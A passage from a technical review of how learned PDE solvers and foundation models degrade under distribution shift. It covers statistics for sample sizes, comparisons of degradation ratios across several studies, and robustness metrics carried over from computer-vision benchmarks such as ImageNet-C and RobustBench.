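The number of networks needed depends mainly on how much the degradation D varies between them. Under the normal approximation, a 95% confidence interval of ±10% around the mean requires (1.96 × standard deviation / (0.1 × mean))² networks.

| Network and stressor | Standard deviation / mean | Networks needed for ±10% | Approximate interval with 5 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
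| FNO, Poisson, finer grid | 0.30 | 36 | ±38% |
| CNO, Black–Scholes, new payoff type | 0.64 | 157 | ±79% |
| DeepONet, Black–Scholes, new payoff type | 0.86 | 283 | ±106% |

By contrast, the CNO's D on the Poisson equation with a finer grid had a standard deviation of only 0.018 around a mean of 1.051, so a few networks would have been enough. Krishnamachari suggests at least 10 runs and considers 30 comfortable. Those numbers are reasonable for the FNO in the first row, but far too small for an accurate mean in the other two rows.

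When the aim is to detect a difference between two designs, Krishnamachari gives a formula for paired runs:

n ≈ 8 × (standard deviation of the paired differences / smallest difference that matters)²

Without pairing, each design needs about 16(s/d)² networks for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d in mean log D at the usual 5% threshold, where s is that design's standard deviation of log D. For instance, a 25% difference in D is 0.22 on the log scale, so if log D has a standard deviation of 0.3 in both designs, each needs about 29 networks.

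The standard deviation usually comes from a pilot of around 10 runs, too few to estimate it precisely. For normal data, the true value could be 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, so the number of networks needed could be from half to more than three times the calculated number. It's sensible to plan for more runs than the formula gives.

A two-sided sign test on four matched seeds can't reach 0.05, as *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* notes. Even if one design beats another on all four, p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. Winning on six out of six would give p ≈ 0.03. The bootstrap doesn't make up for having so few networks. With four, its interval for a mean is typically only about half as wide as the t interval, because it can resample only the four observed values. The study therefore prints all four results beside each interval and uses the bootstrap only to describe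 them.

### An interval for one deployed network

If the mean D over trained CNOs is 12.2 but individual networks range from about 3 to 32, an engineer with a finished network learns much more from testing it, even on a modest number of cases, than from the mean. The network's weights are fixed, so the interval should come from resampling only the test cases, as in the example with eight initial states.

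If one bad prediction could ruin a design, the engineer needs a limit on the error in individual cases, not just on the average. The calculation for the worst of 50 networks also works for test cases. Suppose the network solves 59 independent problems at the lower viscosity and its largest error is 6%. Then, with 95% confidence, its error is at most 6% on at least 95% of problems drawn in the same way. A limit for 99% of problems, at the same confidence, takes 299 cases, each of which requires a run of the reference solver but no further training.

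Choosing the network by its test results would invalidate this guarantee. If the engineer trains five networks and keeps the one with the lowest stressed error, the measured error is probably too low, for the same reason that the worst of five settings is too high. The engineer should choose the network on one set of cases and test it on another. A retrained network needs its own test and interval, because it is another draw from the 3-to-32 range.

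## Does accuracy on familiar data predict robustness?

Someone choosing a learned solver often knows only its error on in-distribution test cases. That would be enough to choose by if the solver with the lowest in-distribution error also had the lowest error under stress. Whether accurate solvers also have lower degradation ratios is a separate question.

The original FNO study provided little evidence on whether accuracy predicts robustness. Huang and colleagues judge that Li and colleagues supported their claim of in-distribution accuracy but did not show that the network generalizes, because the training and test coefficients came from the same random field. Later studies have tested many more designs and conditions.

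### How two solvers can change places

The Poisson equation shows how the better solver on familiar data can become the worse one. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition* studies networks that multiply each wave in the source by a learned number. For wave i, the exact multiplier is 1/λ_i, where λ_i is the square of the wave's angular frequency, and the network uses h_i instead. If the wave has height f_i in the source, the squared error in the slope of the solution is proportional to

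Σ λ_i (1/λ_i − h_i)² f_i²

Training fixes the h_i. A shift in the source changes only the f_i, which decide how much each of the network's mistakes counts.

Suppose the familiar sources for the rod contain sin(πs) with amplitude 1 and sin(5πs) with amplitude 0.1, and the shifted sources swap these amplitudes.

| Solver | Mistake on sin(πs) | Mistake on sin(5πs) | Slope error, familiar sources | Slope error, shifted sources |
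|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 40% | 1.3% | 36% |
| B | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The finer wave contributes so little to the familiar solutions that A's 40% error in it barely changes the average error. A looks more than twice as accurate as B on familiar data, but after the shift its error is 12 times as large as B's. The ranking reverses in the errors themselves, not only in their ratios.

A tester can predict the error without solving the equation by reading the h_i from such a network and the f_i from a new source. In the paper's four experiments, these predictions followed the actual error under every shift, while measures that didn't take the source into account could be misleading. The method requires a network that processes each wave separately. The nonlinear steps in an FNO or a CNO mix the waves, so those networks have no list of multipliers to inspect, and testers have to measure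 the errors instead.

### 750 networks on five equations

Shikhman's stress tests, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, cover more training runs than any other study of this kind. For each of five equations, Shikhman trained 50 FNOs, 50 DeepONets and 50 CNOs. The five stressors are a change in the equation's parameter, a new boundary or terminal condition, a finer grid, a long rollout, and a small perturbation of the input. Not every stressor applies to every equation. For example, the Poisson equation has no time steps to roll out, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation has no adjustable parameter in this set-up.

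The table gives the mean degradation ratio over 50 networks.

| Equation and stressor | FNO | DeepONet | CNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, coefficient scale | 1.99 | 1.27 | 1.09 |
| Poisson, boundary values | 1.50 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Poisson, finer grid | 18.42 | 1.88 | 1.05 |
| Poisson, input perturbation | 11.20 | 1.55 | 1.06 |
| Schrödinger, stronger nonlinearity | 3.87 | 2.23 | 2.62 |
| Schrödinger, finer grid | 1.02 | 0.99 | 2.20 |
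| Schrödinger, long rollout | 1.45 | 0.71 | 1.02 |
| Schrödinger, input perturbation | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Navier–Stokes, viscosity | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Navier–Stokes, finer grid | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.56 |
| Navier–Stokes, long rollout | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.14 |
| Navier–Stokes, input perturbation | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Black–Scholes, volatility | 2.07 | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| Black–Scholes, new payoff type | 6.31 | 2.34 | 12.24 |
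| Black–Scholes, finer grid | 2.24 | 1.29 | 1.40 |
| Black–Scholes, input perturbation | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, long rollout | 1.61 | 0.89 | 1.29 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, input perturbation | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Even by this measure, no design is the most robust in every test. Stressors barely affect the CNO on the Poisson equation, but it has the worst ratio for a new payoff type. A finer grid hurts the FNO far more than the CNO on the Poisson equation, but hurts the CNO more on the Schrödinger and Navier–Stokes equations. DeepONet has the lowest ratio in nine of the 18 rows, though a few of those leads are tiny. A single robustness score for each design would hide these differences. Shikhman's conclusion that failures depend on the design and the equation together is well supported.

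Shikhman's other main conclusion, that strong in-distribution accuracy doesn't reliably predict robustness, is harder to check. A direct check would compare each network's baseline error with its stressed error, and the table contains neither.

On the Navier–Stokes equations, a long rollout multiplied the average error by 3.1 to 3.3 for every design. The design with the lower baseline error therefore probably still had the lower error after the rollout, unless the two baseline errors were within about 5% of each other. The three ratios also nearly agree in four other rows, so in these five rows in-distribution accuracy probably did predict which design would have the lowest stressed error.

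Comparing ratios between equations is riskier, because a larger ratio can correspond to a smaller error. In an earlier version of the study, which concentrated on the FNO, the baseline error was about 1% or less for ordinary option payoffs and perhaps 5–10% for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. If the final networks had similar baseline errors, the FNO's error was about 6% on the new payoffs and 8–16% after a long Kuramoto–Sivashinsky rollout, even though the ratio in the table is about four times as high for the payoffs (6.3 versus 1.6).

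### Explanations and what would test them

Shikhman attributes the poor results on new payoffs to training data that consisted mainly of smooth payoffs. One test payoff is that of a digital option, which pays a fixed amount if the share price ends above a threshold and nothing otherwise, so the payoff has a jump. A trader can approximate a digital option by buying many ordinary call options at one strike price and selling as many at a slightly higher one. The Black–Scholes equation is linear in the payoff, but the networks apparently did not learn this. A solver that had learned it could value the digital option from calls like those in its training data, although any errors in the call prices would be multiplied too.

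Errors may build up during the rollouts because nothing forces the network to conserve the quantities that the true flow conserves. Errors under changed boundary values may arise because the network fitted the narrow range of values in its training data.

These explanations are plausible but unproven, because the tests change the conditions and not the supposed causes. Retraining the networks with more jumps in the training payoffs, then checking whether the ratio falls, could test the payoff explanation. Adding a step that enforces conservation could test the explanation for the rollouts.

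Shikhman's usual explanation for errors on finer grids, that the network can't produce fine detail, doesn't fit the FNO's high ratio on a finer Poisson grid. Poisson solutions contain very little fine detail when the coefficient is smooth, because the equation damps short waves. Missing detail should therefore matter less here than on the Navier–Stokes equations, where the ratio was only 1.03.

It seems more likely that the FNO produced artifacts on the finer grid, such as the stripes that Sakarvadia and colleagues saw in their Darcy predictions. Its ratio of 11.2 for small input perturbations would fit that, since both the finer grid and the perturbations can add fine detail to the input that barely affects the true solution. A very low baseline error would also raise both ratios.

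### Is the FNO the least robust design on the Poisson equation?

The FNO has the highest degradation ratio under all four Poisson stressors, but it doesn't necessarily have the highest error, because error under stress is the degradation ratio times the baseline error. The FNO is still more accurate than the CNO under a given stressor if the CNO's baseline error divided by the FNO's is greater than the FNO's degradation ratio divided by the CNO's.

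| Poisson stressor | How many times the FNO's baseline error the CNO's must be for the FNO to stay ahead |
|---|---|
| Finer grid | 17.5 |
| Input perturbation | 10.6 |
| Coefficient scale | 1.8 |
| Boundary values | 1.4 |

These thresholds are approximate because they use mean ratios. FNOs with low baseline errors probably have high ratios. If so, multiplying the mean ratio by the mean baseline error overstates the FNO's average stressed error, and the true thresholds are somewhat lower.

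The last two thresholds are low enough that the FNO could easily be the better choice under those stressors. The first two are much higher. If the FNO's baseline error were 1%, the CNO's would have to be above 17.5% for the FNO to be more accurate on the finer grid. The sound-scattering results from The Well include even larger gaps between an FNO and a convolutional network.

Shikhman shows the baseline errors only in a chart, so readers can confirm that the FNO is the least robust design on the Poisson equation when robustness is measured by growth in error, but not when it is measured by the errors themselves. On a finer grid and with perturbed inputs, the FNO probably also has the largest error, unless it was far more accurate at baseline. For the other two stressors, the table doesn't show which design is more accurate.

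### Foundation models on a grid of shifts

Chu and colleagues ran fewer repeats but tested far more conditions. Their benchmark, PhysBiasBench, covers five foundation models: DPOT, GPhyT, MORPH, MPP and Poseidon. Each comes in four versions, one trained from scratch and three pretrained at different sizes. The eight test systems include spreading populations, chemical patterns, waves, chaotic fronts and two kinds of fluid flow. Every model receives five frames of a simulation and predicts the next ten, then five more beyond the training length.

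The shifts form a grid that varies the complexity of the initial state, such as the number of blobs in it, and the time between frames. Chu and colleagues set this interval by keeping every frame of a simulation, every second frame, and so on up to every fifth.

| Initial state | Every frame | Every 2nd | Every 3rd | Every 4th | Every 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler than in training | both new | new state | new state | new state | both new |
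| Simple | new step | training | new pairing | new pairing | new step |
| Medium | new step | new pairing | training | new pairing | new step |
| Complex | new step | new pairing | new pairing | training | new step |
| More complex than in training | both new | new state | new state | new state | both new |

The design separates the effect of a new value from that of a new combination of familiar values, which few other tests do. With a balanced mixture of training data, the average relative L2 error over ten steps was 0.225 in the training cells, 0.282 for new pairings of familiar values, 0.287 for new initial states and 0.428 for new time steps. When the initial state and time step were both new, the error was 0.419, no worse than for a new time step alone. The time step was evidently the main difficulty, judging by both the errors and the ratios.

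On the wave equation, the average ratio was about 9 for both the longest and the shortest steps, so the difficulty of predicting longer steps doesn't fully explain the result. The shortest step was half the shortest one used in training. Ten predictions therefore covered half as much time, and successive frames differed less, which should have made the task easier. The five input frames also show how fast the wave is moving, but the models apparently didn't use that information well enough to handle a new step.

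The training data may have discouraged the models from using the motion to infer the step. In the training cells, simple states always come with short steps and complex states with long ones, so a model can guess the step from the state's complexity instead. A new pairing breaks that link, which may explain some of the rise from 0.225 to 0.282. Retraining on all nine combinations of familiar values would test this.

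The initial-state direction also means something different for one system, Kolmogorov flow, in which a regular force stirs a fluid. Chu and colleagues set its complexity by changing the scale of the force. That alters the equation as well as the states, so results for this system are weaker evidence about the effect of new initial states alone.

### More complex training data

Chu and colleagues trained every model on three mixtures of the same total size, one with mostly simple cases, one balanced, and one with mostly complex cases.

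| Test cells | Error, simple mixture | Error, balanced | Error, complex | Mean ratio, simple | Mean ratio, balanced | Mean ratio, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.240 | 0.225 | 0.224 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New pairing | 0.298 | 0.282 | 0.283 | 2.46 | 2.57 | 2.77 |
| New initial state | 0.304 | 0.287 | 0.288 | 2.40 | 2.55 | 2.66 |
| New time step | 0.436 | 0.428 | 0.424 | 4.33 | 4.75 | 4.98 |
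| Both new | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.416 | 4.36 | 4.75 | 4.96 |

Training on the complex mixture instead of the simple one lowered the average error in every group but raised the average ratio in every shifted group. Someone who chose training data by the ratios alone would therefore pick the data that gave the largest errors.

On new time steps, the average error exceeded the average training-cell error by 0.196 with the simple mixture and 0.200 with the complex one, so the gap hardly changed. The ratio of the two averages rose by 4%, from 1.82 to 1.89, while the mean of the individual ratios rose by 15%. Much of that 15% increase probably comes from models with very small baseline errors, which also pull the mean ratio (4.8 for the balanced mixture) far above the median (1.9).

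Most of the gain in accuracy came from moving to the balanced mixture. Going from balanced to complex changed the group averages by at most 0.004 but redistributed the error within the grid. The error fell by 9.5% for complex states with long steps, which are more common in the complex mixture, and rose by 7.6% for simple states with short steps. An engineer who knows which conditions the solver will be used on can therefore train mostly on those, but this doesn't make the solver more accurate in general on conditions outside the training data.

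### Pretraining and model size

A fair test of pretraining compares two copies of the same design, one pretrained and one not. Chu and colleagues ran this comparison for the medium-sized version of each model on each system, averaging the error over the whole grid. Pretraining increased the error in 15 of the 40 comparisons, and the average change was a loss of 2.3%.

The average is misleading because pretraining can reduce an error by at most 100% but can increase it without limit, and Poseidon's error roughly tripled on the Fisher–KPP equation, which models a spreading population. The other 39 comparisons show an average gain of about 2.7%. The tripling may not matter much in practice, since that equation was also the easiest for most models, with a median error of only 0.011 in the training cells. On a decaying fluid flow, pretraining cut Poseidon's error by 38%. The evidence supports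 the claim that the benefit depends on the equation, but not the claim that pretraining is harmful on average.

Larger models usually had lower error. The largest of the three pretrained versions had the lowest error in 23 of the 40 comparisons, but error fell with each increase in size in only 18. A quarter of the results from the medium and large versions were worse than those from the small one.

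The ratios again make the larger and pretrained models look less robust. For the cells with new time steps, the mean ratio was 3.24 for models trained from scratch, 4.22 for small pretrained models and 6.28 for large ones. Chu and colleagues explain that larger and pretrained models often improved more in the training cells than in the shifted ones. Since 22 of the 25 cells lie outside the training data, a model with a lower average error over the whole grid will usually have lower errors under shift too. The larger models' higher ratios therefore mostly reflect uneven improvement, although the exceptions show that size doesn't guarantee any improvement for a particular equation.

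Each of these comparisons rests on a single training run per model, so chance may explain some of the reversals between neighbouring sizes.

### From the first step to the tenth

Across the 160 combinations of model and system that Chu and colleagues compared, error on the first predicted frame was a good guide to error over ten frames. The rank correlation between the two was 0.86, on a scale where 1 means two lists are in the same order and about 0 means the orders are unrelated. First-frame error was almost unrelated in rank to its amplification (the ten-frame error divided by the first-frame error), with a correlation of 0.04.

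Chu and colleagues take this to mean that early accuracy and stability are separate abilities. As with the degradation ratio, a near-zero correlation between the ratio and its divisor also implies a slope of about 1 when the logarithm of ten-frame error is plotted against the logarithm of first-frame error, so halving the first-frame error goes with halving the ten-frame error. This is only approximate because the published figures are rank correlations, but they give no sign that accurate models lose their advantage over ten steps.

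The correlation of 0.86 is less useful for choosing a model for one equation. The 160 combinations include very easy and very hard systems, and an easy system tends to have low errors at both horizons whatever the model. These differences in difficulty alone would produce a high correlation. To choose between models, a tester needs the correlation within each system.

There are clear exceptions within a single system. On the wave equation, MORPH had lower first-frame errors than Poseidon and MPP, but its errors grew very quickly. Its medium pretrained version had an average ten-frame error of 133%, the highest of all 160 combinations, and an amplification of 22.

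Poseidon and DPOT are the opposite case. Poseidon had the lowest average amplification, 2.1, but the highest first-frame error, 0.072. DPOT's average amplification was 4.3 and its first-frame error 0.019. Multiplying these averages roughly estimates the error after ten steps, giving about 0.15 for Poseidon and 0.08 for DPOT. This suggests that DPOT was still more accurate at that point, even though its error grew faster.

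### Does the lead last over a full forecast?

The most recent of these studies, *Beyond Local Accuracy* (Park, Koric and colleagues, 2026), tests whether foundation models keep their advantage when forecasts run well past ten steps, up to about 100 frames. The researchers trained an FNO and a DeepONet from scratch and fine-tuned four foundation models, DPOT, GPhyT, Poseidon and Walrus. They trained all six models on six datasets, using four amounts of training data for each dataset, which made 24 comparisons and 144 trained networks. They scored each network on frames 10 to 20 and then on the whole forecast.

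The main error measure is the one used in The Well, on which predicting the mean everywhere scores about 1.

| Result for the 144 networks | Frames 10–20 | Full forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Error below 1 | 104 | 53 |
| Error above 10 | 0 | 12 |

The error was higher over the full forecast than over the short range for 140 of the 144 networks, with a median increase of 2.04 times. But more often than not, the model with the lowest short-range error also had the lowest error over the full forecast. This is more direct evidence than Chu and colleagues' pooled correlation, because each comparison holds the dataset and the amount of training data fixed. However, nearly two thirds of the networks ended up no better than a prediction of the mean, so the model with the lowest error may still forecast poorly.

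Forecast error and amplification need to be reported separately. Walrus had the lowest full-forecast error in 16 of the 24 comparisons, but ranking the models by amplification would have counted against it, because its median amplification was 2.70, well above the median for all the networks.

Park and colleagues also report that at least one of four fine-tuned foundation models beat both networks trained from scratch in 26 of 30 short-range comparisons, which include a seventh dataset. If all six models were equally good, a foundation model would come first in about 20 of the 30 by chance, so the 26 wins are weaker evidence than they seem. The models differ in design as well as pretraining, so these results can't separate the two effects.

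That helps reconcile the result with the 15 out of 40 comparisons in which pretraining did harm. Park and colleagues mostly used between 1 and 64 training simulations, where knowledge from other equations is likely to help most. Chu and colleagues had 200 simulations for each of three levels of complexity and compared each design with itself.

However, the short-range scores at frame 10 already reflect a distribution shift for four of the six datasets, because their test cases have the lowest and highest Reynolds numbers available, outside the training range. The study therefore shows that a model that leads under one shift usually still leads in a longer forecast. It doesn't test whether a model that leads on familiar data still leads when the shift and the longer forecast are combined.

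### Claims about errors and claims about ratios

Taken together, the three studies support some common claims about robustness only when robustness means a low ratio.

| Claim | As a ratio | In the errors themselves |
|---|---|---|
| The FNO is the least robust design on the Poisson equation | True for all four stressors | Depends on baseline errors that Shikhman doesn't tabulate |
| New time steps do more harm than new initial states | True | True on average |
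| More complex training data makes models less robust | True | False on average |
| Larger pretrained models are less robust | True on average for new time steps | Usually false |
| The most accurate model at short range stays ahead in a longer forecast | Not a question about ratios | Usually true, with some severe exceptions |

Low in-distribution error is a sensible reason to shortlist a solver, since nothing in these studies suggests that less accurate solvers are generally safer, but it isn't a sufficient reason to choose one. MORPH failed on the wave equation within the conditions and forecast length used in training, and its first-frame error did not predict the failure.

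## What carries over from robustness benchmarks in computer vision

Computer vision researchers had common robustness tests for image classifiers several years before the large stress tests of learned PDE solvers. The scoring formulas from those tests need changes for PDEs, partly because the error in a solution has no upper limit. The method for comparing models of different accuracy carries over more easily, as do the lessons about models tuned to a benchmark.

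### ImageNet-C and its fixed reference model

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made a test called ImageNet-C by corrupting its validation images in 15 ways:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
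- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five severities, and the original label stays the correct answer throughout. Let E_s be a classifier's error rate under one corruption at severity s, and A_s the error rate of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. The corruption error is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

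The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, usually as a percentage. The relative version subtracts each model's error on clean images first:

Relative CE = Σ (E_s − E_clean) / Σ (A_s − A_clean)

Both formulas divide by a fixed reference model's results, whereas the degradation ratio divides by the tested model's own baseline error. The results for Gaussian noise show how much the choice of denominator matters.

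| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| Average error with Gaussian noise | 88.6% | about 71% |
| Corruption error | 100 | 80 |
| Relative corruption error | 100 | 104 |
| Degradation ratio | 2.0 | 3.0 |

ResNet-50, a newer network, makes a fifth fewer errors than AlexNet on noisy images. Noise adds about the same number of errors to both networks, but ResNet-50 has the worse degradation ratio because it makes fewer errors on clean images. Over all 15 corruptions, its mCE was 76.7 and its relative mCE was 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet on corrupted images came mostly from better accuracy in general.

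Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others, and they write that any baseline will do. The choice of baseline can't change which of two models scores better on a single corruption, since both have the same divisor, but it does set how much each corruption counts in the average. AlexNet's average errors range only from 56.5% for brightness to 92.3% for impulse noise, so no corruption counts more than about 1.6 times as much as another.

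PDE errors vary far more than image classification errors. Suppose network A has errors of 2% with noisy inputs and 20% at low viscosity, and network B has 4% and 15%. Each network's score is the average of its two errors after each is divided by the reference error for the same stressor. If the reference errors are 4% and 40%, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.69. If both are 20%, A scores 0.55 and B 0.48, so the ranking reverses. A coarse numerical solver is again a sensible reference, but testers should still publish the errors for each stressor separately. Summing errors over severities is also risky for PDEs, because one rollout that blows up at the highest severity can dominate the sum.

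Hendrycks and Dietterich's companion test, ImageNet-P, measures how often a classifier's prediction changes between nearly identical images. A PDE version would measure the output change described earlier, so it would penalise even a perfect solver, because the true solution also changes when the input does.

ImageNet-C is still in use. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports mCE on it and on three other corrupted versions of ImageNet. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity because the object is often no longer visible.

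### New photographs, natural shifts and worst cases

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on new photographs rather than corrupted versions of existing ones. They collected 10,000 images, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. On this test set, known as ImageNet-V2, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. The most accurate model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The most accurate model lost fewer points than AlexNet, but its error rate grew by a factor of 1.6, compared with 1.3 for AlexNet.

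Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images rather than to years of tuning on the old test set. A PDE version of their experiment would be easy to run. A second team could generate test cases from a paper's written description, using its own code and reference solver. If the errors rose noticeably, the published "in-distribution" error would depend on details that the description left out.

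*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. In one, a model must find tumours in tissue slides from a hospital absent from training, and in another it must identify animals photographed by new wildlife cameras. Some datasets test new domains like these, while others change the proportions of familiar groups and score the model on the group where it does worst. *WILDS* includes only shifts that caused a large drop in performance, though the paper also lists several realistic ones that did not. The benchmark is therefore useful for developing better methods, but it can't show how often natural shifts do harm. A survey of PDE stressors should also report those that turn out to be harmless.

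*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark for worst-case testing. It fixes how far an attacker may change an image, for instance by at most 8/255 of the full range in any colour value, then runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the model still classified correctly after the previous ones. A stronger attack might succeed where these fail, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. The benchmark also accepts results from outside attacks. PDE tests need the same arrangement, because the worst error that Sun found depended heavily on how good the search was.

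Croce and colleagues exclude from their benchmark classifiers that run an optimization for each input, because standard attacks work poorly on them. Anyone building a PDE benchmark would have to decide whether to admit methods like NOVA, which refits its final layer to every new problem.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the four main RobustBench rankings held 186 models by 2026, with CIFAR-10 entries dating up to 2024. The most robust model ranked on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack. Bunzel compared the robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found that the robust models were less accurate on clean images, by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 points depending on the ranking. Papers on robust models rarely report this loss of accuracy. The equivalent for a learned solver is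 the rise in baseline error compared with the same network without the defence.

### A line between ordinary and shifted accuracy

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions to separate robustness from general accuracy. Their starting example compares two models under a distribution shift. The first model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, and the second's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate in both conditions but loses more accuracy, and it isn't obvious how much a model with 90% accuracy should lose.

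Their answer was to plot shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy for 78 models without any special training for robustness, and fit a line. They call a model's height above the line its effective robustness:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − shifted accuracy expected from the line

A method can raise effective robustness and still be useless if it lowers accuracy on both the standard and shifted test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same model before the method was applied. For example, on sets of similar video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions had shifted accuracy that was on average 8.5 points below that of the original network.

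The line fits many shifts closely. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They converted each accuracy with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The line then explained 99.6% of the variance for ImageNet-V2 and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line.

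A simple case shows how such a line can arise. Suppose two classes of d-dimensional data have means μ and −μ and the same spread σ in every direction, and a linear classifier has weights θ. Its accuracy is Φ(m), where m = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖). Now let the shift multiply the means by α, multiply the spread by γ, and add a step of length β in a random direction Δ. The new accuracy satisfies

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + β θ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖)

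A random direction in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to θ, so the last term is only about 1/√d in size. The remaining terms give a line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier.

The argument fails if an attacker chooses Δ, or if the shift changes the spread more in some directions than in others. Miller and colleagues confirmed the second condition on CIFAR-10. The fit was poor (R² = 0.44) for ordinary Gaussian noise, which is equally strong in every direction, but good (R² = 0.93) for noise with the same correlations as the images.

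The correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift has other exceptions. On the tumour slides from WILDS, models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored from 50% to 95% at the new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions in which robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated.

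Similar exceptions are likely for learned PDE solvers, especially when a stressor adds waves that the training inputs lacked. In one experiment in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, the sources contained short waves outside the training range. The error correlated strongly with the strength of those waves (0.94), but much less with a prediction based on the network's errors on familiar waves (0.31). Baseline error measures only errors on familiar waves, so a line fitted to it may predict performance poorly under such a shift.

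### Fitting the line for learned solvers

For learned solvers, the natural version is a line fitted to a plot of log stressed error against log baseline error. For example, a tester could train five ordinary networks and then lower the viscosity to stress them.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Network 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline error | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| Stressed error | 6.2% | 8.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% | 24.5% |

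A least-squares fit to the logarithms gives

log(expected stressed error) = log 6.0 + 0.50 × log(baseline error)

with both errors in per cent. In other words, the expected stressed error is 6.0 times the square root of the baseline error. Since the slope is below 1, accurate networks have higher degradation ratios as a matter of course, and the line allows for that.

The tester then makes three variants of network 2. One is trained on noisy inputs, one smooths its inputs heavily, and one is simply larger.

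| Version of network 2 | Baseline error | Stressed error | Expected from the line | Stressed / expected | Stressed / original's 8% | Degradation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy inputs | 3% | 7% | 10.4% | 0.67 | 0.88 | 2.3 |
| Smoothed inputs | 9% | 13% | 18.0% | 0.72 | 1.63 | 1.4 |
| Larger | 1% | 6% | 6.0% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 6.0 |

The stressed error divided by the expected error measures the distance from the line, and a value below 1 means the network did better than expected. Smoothing scores well on the degradation ratio even though it made the network worse in both conditions. Training on noisy inputs is the only change that does better than both the line and the original network, so it is the one to study as a robustness method. The larger network is still the better choice for someone who needs a solver now, because it has the lowest stressed error.

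A line fitted to only five networks is uncertain. If the scatter around it is normally distributed, a new ordinary network with a baseline error near 3% would fall between 0.84 and 1.19 times the expected value 95% of the time. The value of 0.67 is well outside that range, but a value of 0.9 could be ordinary scatter. The tester should fit the line only to ordinary networks and not extend it beyond their range of baseline errors. Each design may also have its own line, as pretrained models sometimes do in vision, so this is worth checking.

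The severity of the shift also needs to be chosen carefully, because once every network has failed, distances from a line are weak evidence of which is more robust. *From Theory to Application* (2025) tested three neural operators on two sets of unfamiliar inputs, the second further from the training data than the first. For the Poisson equation, the errors were 13.5% to 34.1% on the first set and above 100% for all three operators on the second.

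If the baseline and stressed errors were available for each of Shikhman's 750 networks, they would provide 150 points for each combination of equation and stressor, which would be a good test of whether such lines exist for PDEs.

### Training to the test

Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training on the 15 corruptions and supplied four others for tuning. That rule was too weak. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) points out that a method can leave out motion blur itself and still train on overlaid, slightly shifted copies of an image, which look much like motion blur.

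To measure the effect, they created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary network performed about equally well on the new set and on ImageNet-C, then tested networks trained partly on altered images.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment (automatically chosen edits) | 55.0% | 55.7% |
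| AugMix (mixtures of simple edits) | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Every such method did 0.7 to 7.3 points worse on the dissimilar corruptions. Patch Gaussian's advantage over ordinary training shrank from 8.8 points to 1.1. Five networks whose robustness came mainly from other sources showed no consistent loss, so the new corruptions weren't just harder. The methods do help in general, but less than their ImageNet-C results suggested.

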